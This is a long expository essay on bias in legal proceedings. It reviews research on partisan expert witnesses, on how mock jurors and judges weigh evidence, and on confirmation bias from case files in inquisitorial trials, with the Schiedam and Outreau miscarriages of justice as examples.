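Lawyers owe their clients loyalty, but expert witnesses are supposed to give the same opinion whoever pays them. In Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues' *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists were paid to score offenders on two standard scales, the PCL-R (a clinician's rating of psychopathic traits) and the Static-99 (a more mechanical measure of the risk of reoffending). Each expert met a real lawyer and believed they were working for either the prosecution or the defence, but all of them received the same four files.

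Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the gap on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist, averaged about three points in the three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. If the gaps were symmetrical around their three-point average, the defence expert gave the higher score in nearly another third. Experts therefore differed a good deal regardless of who had hired them, and allegiance added to those differences.

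Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) acknowledge in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that in real cases the gap could also arise because lawyers pick experts who already agree with them. Random assignment rules that out in the experiment, but selection probably adds to the bias in court. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would work on death penalty cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The eighteen were more strongly opposed to the death penalty than the 140 who would work for anyone.

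Follow-up surveys showed that the experts in the 2013 experiment knew about allegiance in general but often thought they were immune to it. Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their own scores to compare with other people's, and many still did not believe they had been affected.

### Attempts to correct the bias

Asking people to be neutral has not removed the bias. Simon's investigators showed it despite instructions to be fair. In Spamann's last two semesters, half the students saw a message telling them to answer as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points among these students and 31 among others who had received their roles in class. That difference could easily be chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect.

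More demanding exercises have worked somewhat better. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, had 166 people each advise one side of a civil dispute. The claimants' advisers expected an award 69 per cent higher than the defendants' advisers did. Jeklic tried warning people about the bias, asking them to take the opponent's perspective, and having them make a second estimate assuming the first was wrong. These methods reduced the bias but did not remove it.

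Spamann cites two studies in which the bias disappeared. In one, people wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. In the other, participants separately estimated each probability in a Bayesian calculation, and the experimenter showed them what their estimates implied. Neither study used lawyers or legal questions. Because lawyers weigh opposing arguments all the time, and Spamann's students were learning to do so, the exercises might not help them as much.

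A formal method for experts has also had disappointing results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with training in assessing witnesses an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Each had supposedly been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Half of them used a matrix to test each piece of evidence against three explanations: the abuse happened, the child was lying, or someone had influenced the child's account. This half was told to prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

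Which side hired the participants made no significant difference to how credible they found the allegation, but it did affect which evidence they called most important. The defence's experts put more weight on reasons for doubt than the victim's experts did, and the matrix did not reduce this difference. However, the difference only just reached significance. The hiring parties' letters also argued for their positions, so some participants may have been responding to the arguments rather than to the role.

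### When opposite biases cancel

In his review *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), Simon argues that an adversarial role distorts how people interpret evidence, as well as their beliefs, judgments and even emotions. He blames the resulting harm on the American attachment to a combat model of law. A defender of the model can reply that it never relied on unbiased advocates. If the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each overrate their own case, a judge who hears both may end up near the truth.

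Averaging the two sides' accounts cancels their biases if the biases are equally strong. Suppose a fair score for an offender is 25. If the experts report 27 and 23, the midpoint is correct, but if they report 29 and 24, it is 26.5. The evidence on whether real biases match is mixed. In Spamann's experiment, the justices' 40 per cent was statistically indistinguishable from the 35 per cent midway between the two sides. In Engel and Glöckner's first experiment, the prosecution side's ratings moved more than three times as far toward guilt as the defence side's moved toward innocence. But that experiment had no neutral group, and neutral readers might also have moved toward guilt, since most of the judges would have convicted. A mismatch is more dangerous if the court chooses one account instead of averaging, because the choice can favour the more extreme side, as in the model by Froeb and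 colleagues.

Engel and Glöckner's ratings also suggest how a judge could do better than averaging. Their students played down the other side's evidence but barely inflated their own. If lawyers do the same, a judge could rely on the prosecutor's account of the incriminating evidence and the defence lawyer's account of the rest, and largely ignore what each says about the other side's evidence. This would fail if one side had no evidence to present or both sides overlooked the same fact.

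Even if experts' biases cancel out on average, they may not cancel out in a particular trial. The court hears only one pair of experts, and one may be strongly partisan and the other hardly at all. A judge who discounted both equally would be unfair to the more objective one.

### Decisions without a neutral listener

In a negotiation, nobody averages the two sides' estimates, and opposite biases push the parties apart. For example, if a civil claim is worth $100,000 and the advisers disagree by as much as Jeklic's did, the claimant's adviser might expect $130,000 and the defendant's $77,000. If each side would save $20,000 in costs by settling, the claimant will accept no less than $110,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $97,000, so they go to court. With accurate advisers, they could have settled for any sum between $80,000 and $120,000.

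Engel and Glöckner's third experiment shows a similar gap in plea bargaining. A conviction would cost the employee 100 days' income. Students on the prosecution side demanded 70 days on average, while those on the defence side offered 18. Half of the defence side refused to bargain, which counted as an offer of zero, but the gap remained significant without the refusals. Beliefs probably explain only part of the gap, since the two sides' estimates of the probability of guilt would justify figures of about 65 and 49 days. Splitting the difference between demand and offer also rewards some haggling, although the instructions were meant to discourage it.

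A completed plea bargain can reflect one side's bias more than the other's. In Simon and Melnikoff's *Zeal Spillovers* (2024), lay people simulating prosecutors' work showed partisan bias both in deciding whether to seek an indictment and in their judgments before plea negotiations. Simon and Melnikoff point out that the usual defence of partisanship is weak at these stages, because prosecutors decide on indictments alone and enter plea negotiations with far more power and information than the defendant. The participants were not prosecutors, so the simulation shows that such a bias is plausible but doesn't measure how large it is in practice.

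Police inquiries come earlier still. Simon told O'Sullivan that officers are instructed to be objective but face many pressures to prosecute and close cases. If they discount a witness and never take her statement, a judge cannot make up for the omission by listening to both lawyers. The defence would have to find her, or at least notice the gap in the file, and it may not. In a study of felony cases in four Texas counties, summarised by National Affairs, a substantial number of defence lawyers never opened the evidence that the prosecution had sent them.

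## How jurors and judges respond to persuasive advocacy

Even when both sides have presented their evidence, the verdict depends on how the fact-finder judges it. Things that have little to do with the truth may persuade jurors. A juror may doubt a study for a good reason, such as a missing control group, or a poor one, such as an expert's nervous voice. An expert's qualifications, which American judges tell jurors to consider, fall in between because they are weak evidence of whether he is right.

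Experimenters can separate the effect of presentation from the effect of evidence by staging a trial for mock jurors, volunteers who act as a jury. If the experimenters keep the facts the same and change only the presentation, any change in the verdicts comes from something unrelated to truth. If they weaken the evidence and the verdicts stay the same, the jurors have missed a difference that matters.

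### Evidence as a story

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, asked people from jury pools to decide a criminal case. They concluded that jurors arrange the evidence into a story about who did what and why, then choose the verdict that fits the story best, rather than adding up the points for and against the defendant. In the tavern killing, a juror might find self-defence if her story begins with the dead man's threat a week earlier, but murder if it begins with the quarrel.

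In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), Pennington and Hastie describe the story a juror forms about a case as a summary that stands between the juror and the evidence. This summary can distort the evidence. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) cites research in which mock jurors recognised evidence better if it supported their preferred verdict. Some also remembered things that fitted the story but that no witness had mentioned.

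An advocate can make a story easier or harder for jurors to build without changing any facts. In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie gave people the same evidence in a murder case but arranged each side's evidence either in the order of the events or witness by witness, as trials usually do. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78 per cent of participants convicted, compared with 31 per cent when only the defence's did. When both sides used the same arrangement, about 60 per cent convicted. Two equally skilful lawyers would therefore largely cancel each other out, but a lawyer who tells the story well gains a lot against one who doesn't.

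### Voice, clarity and credentials

Lind, who had worked with Thibaut and Walker, later studied how witnesses speak. In the summer of 1974, he and his colleagues recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, more than 150 hours in all. Conley, O'Barr and Lind's *Power of Language* (1978) describes the speaking styles they found. It became known for the finding that listeners believe witnesses less if they speak in a "powerless" style, with many hedges and hesitations. Hesitation can be a sign of real doubt, but it can also reflect a witness's social position, and in that case a jury that believes her less because of it is making an error.

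Later researchers have doubted how generally a forceful style makes speakers more credible. *"Powerful/Powerless" language in court* criticises the design of the Durham research. In *She was quite capable of asserting herself*, Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich studied a Canadian rape trial and argued that a forceful style does not have this effect for every speaker.

For expert witnesses, clarity may matter more than status. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three studies in which 1,853 people read about a murder and about DNA from the victim's car door. The expert had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree. Jurors thought the expert with the doctorate knew more, but did not convict more often on his word. How satisfying jurors found the explanation predicted verdicts in all three studies. In the first, each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction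 scale nearly doubled the odds of a guilty vote.

However, participants gave their verdict before they rated the explanation, so some may have rated it highly because they had already voted to convict. In the third study, Gittings and colleagues compared a clear version of the explanation with a muddled one. The clear version made the expert seem more knowledgeable, which predicted guilty votes, but it had no significant overall effect on verdicts. The researchers think the two versions were too similar. A clear explanation of an unreliable test might satisfy jurors just as well as one of a reliable test.

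Credentials seem to matter more when jurors cannot follow the testimony. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made the plaintiff ill. Strong credentials made an expert more persuasive only when his testimony was highly complex. Each version of the trial had so few participants that the result is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the maths experiments of Boudreau and McCubbins, in which the experts' arguments helped on easy problems but not hard ones.

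### Safeguards against bad science

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The justices expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the damage from any that got through. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has tested these expectations for three decades and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

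In one study, judges read about an expert who planned to testify in a workplace harassment case on the basis of her own experiment. Different judges read different versions, which varied only in how well she had run the experiment. In some versions it had no control group, or it had a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Judges were as willing to admit the flawed research as the sound research. Lawyers who read the same material did no better. Whatever the study's quality, 95 per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude the research. They rarely planned to cross-examine the expert about such flaws, and they questioned the sound study's design as often as the flawed ones.

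Jurors missed the same problems. Cross-examination helped them notice a missing control group if the questioner understood the science, but not that a measure failed to capture what the expert said it captured, or that a psychological test gave unreliable results.

In a 2008 study by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors read the transcript of a criminal trial in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. The prosecution called no expert, one who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, regardless of whether the defence expert's research was sound or whether the prosecution's expert had discussed that research.

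The jurors had become sceptical of all the expert testimony. Kovera explains on her laboratory's *Expert Evidence* page that a clash of experts seems to make jurors think that experts are "hired guns" and that scientists disagree about the question.

Suppose jurors believe 60 per cent of defence experts, whether their research is good or bad. A useful safeguard might change this to 70 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad. In Levett and Kovera's study, opposing experts had an effect more like lowering both figures to 45 per cent. That harms an innocent defendant with a good expert as much as a guilty one with a bad expert, so it makes conviction more likely without improving discrimination, the jury's ability to tell guilty from innocent.

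The result fits poorly with Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which a judge only has to look at what two opposed parties produce, because some of Levett and Kovera's jurors received the relevant criticism and could not use it. Jurors in a later experiment had more success when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain each flaw and why it undermined the other expert's conclusion.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, also found a kind of cross-examination that worked. They had 192 students, in 32 six-person juries, hear a recorded trial about whether PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. One expert described a well-designed, published study of rats, and the other an unpublished study without a control group. The lawyers questioned both about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard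 the second expert questioned about his study's flaws. The table gives the average credibility rating of each expert on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Expert | Credentials questioned: before deliberation | After deliberation | Credentials and flaws questioned: before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong study | 4.64 | 4.76 | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Weak study | 4.88 | 4.36 | 4.45 | 3.52 |

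At first, questioning the weak expert about his study only led jurors to trust the two experts equally. After discussing the case, they clearly trusted the strong expert more than the weak one. They also trusted the strong expert more than they had before, so they had not simply become sceptical of everyone. On a 22-point scale that combined a juror's verdict with her confidence in it, jurors who heard about the flaws in the weak expert's study were only about one point closer to the right answer.

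This experiment also gave cross-examination an advantage it may not have in court, because only the weak expert had to answer questions about his methods. If real lawyers behave like those in Kovera's study, they will attack the sound research too. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a 2024 systematic review, discusses a mock rape trial in which cross-examination reversed the effect of expert testimony, although critics thought the questioning went further than a real court would allow.

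### Experts who do not know who hired them

Jurors who cannot judge an expert's methods might still be able to judge whether the expert is independent. In a proposal called blind expertise, a litigant asks an intermediary to choose and pay an expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side wants the opinion. This should remove the allegiance to the hiring side that Murrie and Boccaccini found among forensic psychologists, provided the expert cannot guess the side from the file.

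In Robertson and Yokum's *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (2012), a national sample of 275 people watched an online video of a malpractice trial with two medical experts. In some versions one of the experts was blinded, and in others neither was. The doctor in the video had been negligent, but only 46 per cent of jurors said so when neither expert was blinded. A blinded expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called him, and changed the average damages by more than $100,000. At those odds, the share finding negligence would rise to about 63 per cent if the patient's expert was blinded, and fall to about 30 per cent if the doctor's was.

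The jurors responded strongly to blinding, which does bear on whether an expert is right. But when the blinded expert was on the wrong side, the jurors' trust led them further from the right answer. Whether blinding improves verdicts depends on how often blinded experts are right, which this experiment did not test, and on the rules for calling them. If a litigant could consult several blinded experts and call only the one who agreed with him, the jury would be trusting an opinion he had selected.

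### What juries do well, and what deliberation adds

Jurors are not always more persuaded by an expert who seems more knowledgeable. Diamond and Casper, in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992), showed adults called for jury service a videotaped price-fixing case. In one version an expert used a statistical model, and in another an expert used a more concrete comparison. Jurors thought the statistician knew more but was harder to understand, and found the two about equally persuasive. They were also more likely to follow an instruction if the judge gave a reason for it. Diamond and Casper saw jurors as actively interpreting evidence, while much legal doctrine treats them as passively absorbing it.

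*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews research on real and mock trials and reports that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than any other factor. This is good evidence that jurors are not easily led astray, but some of these studies use the jurors' own ratings of strength, and a well-told story could raise both the rating and the chance of a favourable verdict.

Hans also points out that jurors need to understand only as much science as the dispute requires. She cites a trade secrets case in which the chemistry mystified the jurors, but almost all of them favoured a sensible verdict because the case did not depend on the chemistry.

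But jurors who follow the evidence can still let other things affect how they interpret it. In an experiment that Hans describes, a speeding driver caused an accident while hurrying home to hide either an anniversary present or some cocaine. People blamed the driver more in the cocaine version, although the accident was the same.

Group discussion might correct such errors, but the evidence is mixed. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 80 per cent of the students' remarks about the experts concerned the substance of the testimony. Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the stronger research. About six could not agree within half an hour, so about 13 chose the wrong verdict. When the lawyers had questioned only the experts' credentials and pay, discussion seemed to make the less reflective jurors slightly less accurate.

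Salerno and colleagues also found that juries did better when they talked somewhat more about the experts' credentials and fees, but only if they had heard about the flaws and the jurors who raised these points already favoured the stronger expert. The experimenters had made sure that credentials did not indicate which expert was right. Some jurors appear to have persuaded others of the right answer with irrelevant arguments, though the overall link between such talk and better decisions only just reached statistical significance.

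Jurors' attitudes can also survive deliberation. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, Willmott and Woodhams (2025) had 13 twelve-person mock juries watch a re-enactment of a real rape case. Participants who believed more myths about rape were more likely to vote not guilty both before and after deliberation. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* (2025) cites research suggesting that at most 15 per cent of jurors change their minds during deliberation.

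### How far mock juries resemble real ones

In *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, MacCoun (2005) defends the use of mock juries. He separates three questions: whether the case materials resemble a trial, whether the participants resemble jurors, and whether it matters that the verdict affects no real defendant. On the first two, he relies on Brian Bornstein's 1999 analysis of twenty years of research. Bornstein found little sign that results differed systematically between written and videotaped trials, or between students and other adults.

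The third question, whether mock jurors behave like real ones, is harder because very few experiments have compared them with people who believed their verdict was real. Some of these studies found mock jurors more lenient, some less lenient and some no different, and MacCoun knew of no such study after 1986. He argues that no theory gives a strong reason to expect real jurors to reason in a fundamentally different way. They may be more afraid than mock jurors of convicting an innocent person, but they should also be more afraid of freeing a guilty one.

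MacCoun's argument gives more reason to trust the direction of the findings than their size. Participants in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2024) spent an average of 14 minutes on the first study and 8 on the second, while real jurors may sit for weeks. An expert's manner may influence jurors less after days of testimony. But real scientific testimony is also much harder to follow, and in Cooper and colleagues' experiment credentials mattered most when testimony was hard to follow. Realistic studies are expensive and therefore rare. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found only ten studies of how the available verdicts affect jurors, and some of those used transcripts or audio recordings.

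### Whether judges do better

Inquisitorial procedure relies on professional judges, so it matters whether training and experience protect them from the mistakes jurors make. MacCoun warns that a difference between judges and jurors does not show which of them is right. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by giving judges problems in which logic or the law determines which information should count.

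Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, two law professors and a federal magistrate judge, gave hypothetical cases to 167 federal magistrate judges for a study published in 2001. In one, a truck with faulty brakes had badly injured a man, and the judges had to decide his compensation. Some first had to rule on a motion arguing that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion had no merit, but judges who had seen it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among those who had not. This effect of a number on a later estimate is called anchoring, and a party can exploit it just by mentioning a figure.

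Engel's *Judicial Decision-Making* (2022) surveys this research and finds that judges share many other common weaknesses. Once they know an event happened, they overestimate how predictable it was, and when they assess evidence of something, they neglect how rare it is in general. Engel also cites a finding that panels make fewer errors than individuals, and that combining separate votes is enough to produce this gain.

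Judges seem to have an advantage in legal reasoning. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), gave two problems in interpreting statutes, both designed to provoke political bias, to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The public's answers followed their cultural values, and the students' did so almost as much. The judges and lawyers largely agreed with one another whatever their outlook. But the judges were as divided as everyone else about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues concluded that professional judgment protects against this kind of bias only within legal reasoning. Deciding whom to believe about a tavern fight, or whether a chemical causes cancer, is closer to the questions on which the judges split.

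Judges also struggle to put aside what they should not have heard. In 2004, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski reported experiments in which some judges learned inadmissible information and others did not. A party's demand at a settlement conference affected the damages the judges awarded. A rape complainant's sexual history and a privileged conversation between lawyer and client also influenced their decisions. But when they ruled on whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search, they managed to ignore what the search had found.

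Jurors were less able than judges to ignore what a police search had found. In research that Diamond and Casper describe, mock jurors heard a man sue the police over an allegedly illegal search of his flat. If the police had found evidence of a crime, the jurors remembered the testimony in a way that favoured the officers, including details no witness had mentioned. Judges could set the result of a search aside, perhaps because they rule on searches often and know that the result is not supposed to count. However, a judge who sits alone has usually seen evidence before she excludes it, whereas a jury may never see it.

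## Investigating judges and the influence of the case file

In a typical continental trial, the presiding judge reads the case file before hearing any witnesses because, as Damaska noted, she needs it to question them. The file gives her a tentative account of the case, which influences the questions she asks and the answers she believes. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence that fits a view already formed. Unlike role-induced bias, it can affect a judge who has not taken a side.

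Judges usually read the prosecution's account first. Like Freedman, the German criminal law professor Bernd Schünemann argued that the file mostly reflects the work of the police. German courts also make a formal commitment before a trial can open, because they must read the file and find that a conviction is likely. Damaska thought judges' awareness of the danger of prejudging a case reduced it somewhat, but he also mentioned German critics who called the questioning judge's position "psychologically unbearable".

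The file can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In the tavern killing, suppose the judge starts out thinking murder and self-defence equally likely, then reads the friend's statement, which is three times as likely if the killing was murder. She should now put the probability of murder at 75 per cent. When the friend repeats his account in court, she learns little and should stay near 75, but if she treats his testimony as fresh confirmation, she moves to 90. The stranger then testifies that the dead man swung the bottle first, which is equally strong evidence for self-defence. This would bring her back to 50 per cent if she had counted the friend's account once, but because she counted it twice, she is still at 75.

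### Schünemann's experiments

In the 1980s, Schünemann tested the file's influence by simulating a German trial on a computer, as Pereira (2020) describes in *Juiz das Garantias*. He varied whether participants had read the investigation file and whether they could question the witnesses. His predictions came from the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and try to reduce the conflict. He expected judges who knew the file to overrate information that agreed with it, underrate information that did not, and look for more that agreed.

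Cabral and Araújo (2023), in *A Teoria da Dissonância Cognitiva e a Imparcialidade do Juiz*, summarise the results. Every judge who had read the file convicted, and those who had not were divided. Schünemann then asked the participants what the witnesses had said. Those who had read the file got 60 per cent of the answers right and the others 70 per cent. The file readers had barely noticed the testimony that helped the defence, and remembered mainly the incriminating points they already knew. Judges who could question the witnesses paid closer attention, but the file readers asked the most questions and remembered less of the answers than judges who had not read the file.

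The memory test is better evidence of bias than the verdicts or the number of questions asked, because its questions had right answers. A judge who forgets what the defence witnesses said cannot weigh their testimony properly, however good the file is. The verdicts alone do not prove that the file readers were biased, because they had more information than the others, and if the file was accurate, some of their convictions may have been correct. Asking more questions does not show that a judge only wants confirmation either, since someone who knows the case has more to ask about.

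The groups were also small by today's standards. If a group had eight judges, for example, and the true conviction rate for such judges was 70 per cent, all eight would still convict about one time in seventeen. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the 100 per cent conviction rate.

Schünemann's results and similar American experiments supported a kind of trial that neither Germany nor the United States had, in which the judge questions witnesses actively but knows nothing of the case beforehand. Damaska's point about the need for the file suggests that such a judge would struggle. One solution is to have the parties question each witness first, so that the judge learns enough from the hearing to ask follow-up questions, but she would then depend on the parties to bring out the main facts.

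### Following the prosecutor

Schünemann also described an "alliance effect", in which judges tend to be guided by the prosecutor's assessment of the case but give less weight to the defence lawyer's. Chaves Junior and Grachinski (2023), in *Imparcialidade Subjetiva do Juiz no Processo Penal como Elemento Estruturante*, attribute this partly to the similar ways in which judges and prosecutors are recruited and promoted in Brazil, and partly to the stereotype of the defence lawyer as a defender of crooks. They also report that the more a judge had been involved with the investigation, the less interest he took in the defence's questions to witnesses.

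This effect is hard to measure in real courts. A sentence close to the prosecutor's request could mean that the judge deferred to the prosecutor, or that both judged the case sensibly. Comparing it with the defence's proposal would help, but some of the court data lacked that figure. There is also a simpler mechanism. The prosecutor usually names a sentence before the defence does, and Engel cites experiments suggesting that this figure anchors the judge's decision. If so, changing who speaks first might weaken the prosecutor's influence without any change to judges' careers.

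### Smaller effects in newer experiments

In a more recent German experiment, 143 judges and prosecutors read a short case in which a father was suspected of severely injuring his child, then a witness report that supported the suspicion. A second witness had heard the attacker's voice. Half the participants read that she recognised it as the father's, and the other half read that it sounded much too young to be his. Everything else about her and the circumstances was the same.

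The participants rated the conditions in which the witness had heard the voice as worse when she contradicted the suspicion, but the difference was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. They considered her equally trustworthy and her report about equally reliable in both versions. It would have been reasonable to rate her report somewhat lower when she contradicted the suspicion, because a witness who contradicts good evidence is more likely to be mistaken. But the rating of the conditions should not have changed, because both versions described them identically.

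The researchers repeated the test online with 519 students, about two-fifths of them studying law. On a nine-point scale, the students rated the conditions 5.62 when the witness supported the suspicion and 4.87 when she contradicted it. They also rated the contradicting report slightly less reliable. Law students did no better than the others. Weakening the initial suspicion by removing the first witness did not reduce the bias.

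Only 14 of the 143 professionals had heard of confirmation bias, and leaving them out did not change the results. Judges may know the danger by another name, but this finding makes Damaska's reassurance about their awareness of it less convincing.

The effect may be smaller than Schünemann's because the task was much less demanding. The participants read a short vignette instead of a full file, and had not decided that a conviction was likely. They also rated a written report that they could reread, whereas Schünemann's judges had to notice and remember spoken answers.

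A file can also mislead because of how the police write it. *Corrections in written records of police investigative interviews* (2017) tested whether handwritten changes to the record of a suspect's police interview would count against him with 199 Swiss criminal judges. The suspect denied the crime. The changes did not make his statement less credible to the judges, but there were signs that they thought him more likely to be guilty. If that result holds, a suspect who corrects an inaccurate police summary may do himself some harm.

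Files may also contain material that the court should not use. In 2024, Engel, Golder and Rahal reported experiments with 1,432 American lay people. Learning of a defendant's criminal record did not make participants significantly more likely to find him guilty, but evidence from an unauthorised wiretap had a strong effect. Attempts to correct for this effect reduced it but did not eliminate it. Professional judges have had similar trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence.

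### Judges who have already made a decision

Moa Lidén, Minna Gräns and Peter Juslin (2019) tested whether ordering a suspect's detention affects a judge's later verdict. They gave Swedish judges fictitious cases in which either the judge or a colleague had ordered detention, and asked them to assess guilt. The judges were more likely to find the defendant guilty when they had ordered the detention themselves.

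The comparison tests a remedy, since a country can require a different judge to conduct the trial. The study also tested reducing the judges' mental load, but changing the judge looked more promising. However, an earlier detention decision did not affect how judges evaluated a new piece of ambiguous evidence. The commitment may therefore influence the final judgment without distorting every step towards it, or the study may have been too small to detect the distortion.

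Pereira gives a reason to expect that ordering detention has only a limited effect on a judge's verdict. Detention usually requires grounds for suspicion, whereas conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a judge can order detention and later acquit without contradicting himself. On Festinger's theory, acquitting should then cause him little discomfort. But a German judge who opens a trial has already found a conviction likely, so an acquittal may look like an admission that he was wrong. For this reason Pereira warns against applying Schünemann's findings directly to Brazil. The Swedish result suggests that Pereira may be relying too much on logic, since judges can feel committed to a decision that does not strictly bind them.

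Field data cannot easily settle the matter. In the United States, studies that use the random assignment of bail judges show that pretrial detention makes a conviction more likely, but largely because more defendants plead guilty, and a detained person may do so just to get home. Courts tend to detain people against whom the evidence is strong, so a simple comparison of detained and released defendants would exaggerate any bias.

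An early view of the case can also influence what investigators look for next. In 2010, the Dutch psychologist Eric Rassin and two colleagues had people read a criminal case and choose further investigations, some likely to incriminate the suspect and others likely to clear him. The stronger the evidence participants had already seen, the more they preferred incriminating investigations. This is a bad way to test a strong suspicion, because another incriminating item adds little, while a single alibi could overturn the case. In two later experiments, Rassin found that people rated the same piece of evidence as stronger when it followed evidence pointing the same way.

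An investigator who behaves like this will produce a one-sided file in good faith, and a judge who reads it cannot consider an alibi that nobody looked for.

### Schiedam and Outreau

In June 2000, a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam, and killed a ten-year-old girl. Her friend, an eleven-year-old boy, survived by pretending to be dead. The police came to suspect Kees Borsboom, a passer-by who had phoned for help. He confessed during questioning and soon withdrew the confession. The boy's description of the attacker did not fit Borsboom, and detectives pressed the boy about whether he was telling the truth. DNA from the scene did not match Borsboom either. The trial court and the appeal court still convicted him. In 2004 another man confessed, and his DNA matched.

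The senior prosecutor Frits Posthumus led the official inquiry, which reported in 2005. He concluded that the police and prosecutors had fixed on Borsboom and given too little weight to evidence that pointed elsewhere, and that the courts had not received a full account of the DNA findings. The inquiry focused on the investigation rather than the judges. Dutch trials rely heavily on written records, so the judges would mostly have read the confession and the boy's account as the police had written them up. Confirmation bias may have contributed to the judges' error, but a neutral judge could have made the same error with the same file.

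In 2001, a woman in Outreau, in northern France, who had abused her own children accused many other people, including neighbours, a priest and a taxi driver. Fabrice Burgaud, a young investigating judge in his first post, led the inquiry. One of the accused, Daniel Legrand, tried to expose her as a liar by inventing a story about the murder of a little girl. The woman confirmed the story and added details. The police dug for a body and found none.

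An investigator open to the possibility that she was lying would have had a very strong test of her account, but the case against the others went ahead. Many of them spent years in detention. At the first trial, in 2004, the court convicted ten of the seventeen defendants, including four who admitted guilt. The other six who were convicted appealed, and a second court acquitted them all in December 2005.

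In 2006, a parliamentary commission criticised Burgaud's handling of the case, but it also found failures by the prosecutor, the expert witnesses, and the court that reviewed the investigation and the detentions. Many magistrates had looked at the case and let it continue. The commission recommended that panels of judges conduct investigations. Parliament passed a law requiring this in 2007, but postponed it repeatedly and abandoned it in 2016, so France never tested whether panels would do better.

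Neither case shows how often such errors happen, and wrongful convictions also occur in adversarial countries. The cases are useful because the inquiries could trace how the suspicion persisted despite contrary evidence, which is rarely possible from a one-word verdict.

### Safeguards inside inquisitorial systems

Defenders of inquisitorial procedure reply that it does not depend on a single judge being unbiased. The person who investigates does not decide the case, investigators must look for evidence on both sides, the court must explain its verdict, and another court can rehear the case.

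The European Court of Human Rights has insisted on separating investigation from trial. It found a violation in *Piersack v. Belgium* (1982), where the trial judge had earlier headed the prosecution department handling the case, and in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), where he had been the investigating judge. But as Pereira explains, the court held that earlier decisions on detention do not normally cast doubt on a judge's impartiality. It made an exception in *Hauschildt v. Denmark* (1989) because the law required the judge to find a particularly strong suspicion of guilt before ordering detention, which was too close to the question at trial.

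The court asked whether a defendant could reasonably fear bias, not whether judges are biased. The Swedish experiment suggests that the risk of bias may extend to some of the cases the court accepts.

Having a different judge try the case does not remove the file, however. France had separated the investigating and trial roles long before Outreau. Brazil created a separate judge for the investigation in 2019, and in August 2023 its Supreme Court upheld the change but struck down the rule that would have kept the investigation file from the trial judge. Separating the roles addresses the commitment that Lidén and colleagues studied, but not the prior knowledge that Schünemann studied. Italy has tried to limit that knowledge by keeping most of the file from the trial court.

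Pereira puts more weight on written reasons and appeals. He thinks the first judge's private conviction matters less than critics suppose, because a criminal case is one continuous effort in which later courts check the reasoning of earlier ones. A judge who has to explain in writing why she disbelieved a defence witness may also realise that she had no good reason to.

But coherent reasons can still be wrong. In 2005 a German court convicted the farmer Rudolf Rupp's wife and the former boyfriend of one of his daughters of killing him, cutting up his body and feeding it to the farm animals. The police had found no blood at the supposed scene. In 2009 Rupp's body was found in his car in the Danube, but a court at first refused a retrial. It reasoned that even if he had died in some other way, the finding that the two had planned and carried out the killing still stood. They eventually won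 a new trial and were acquitted.

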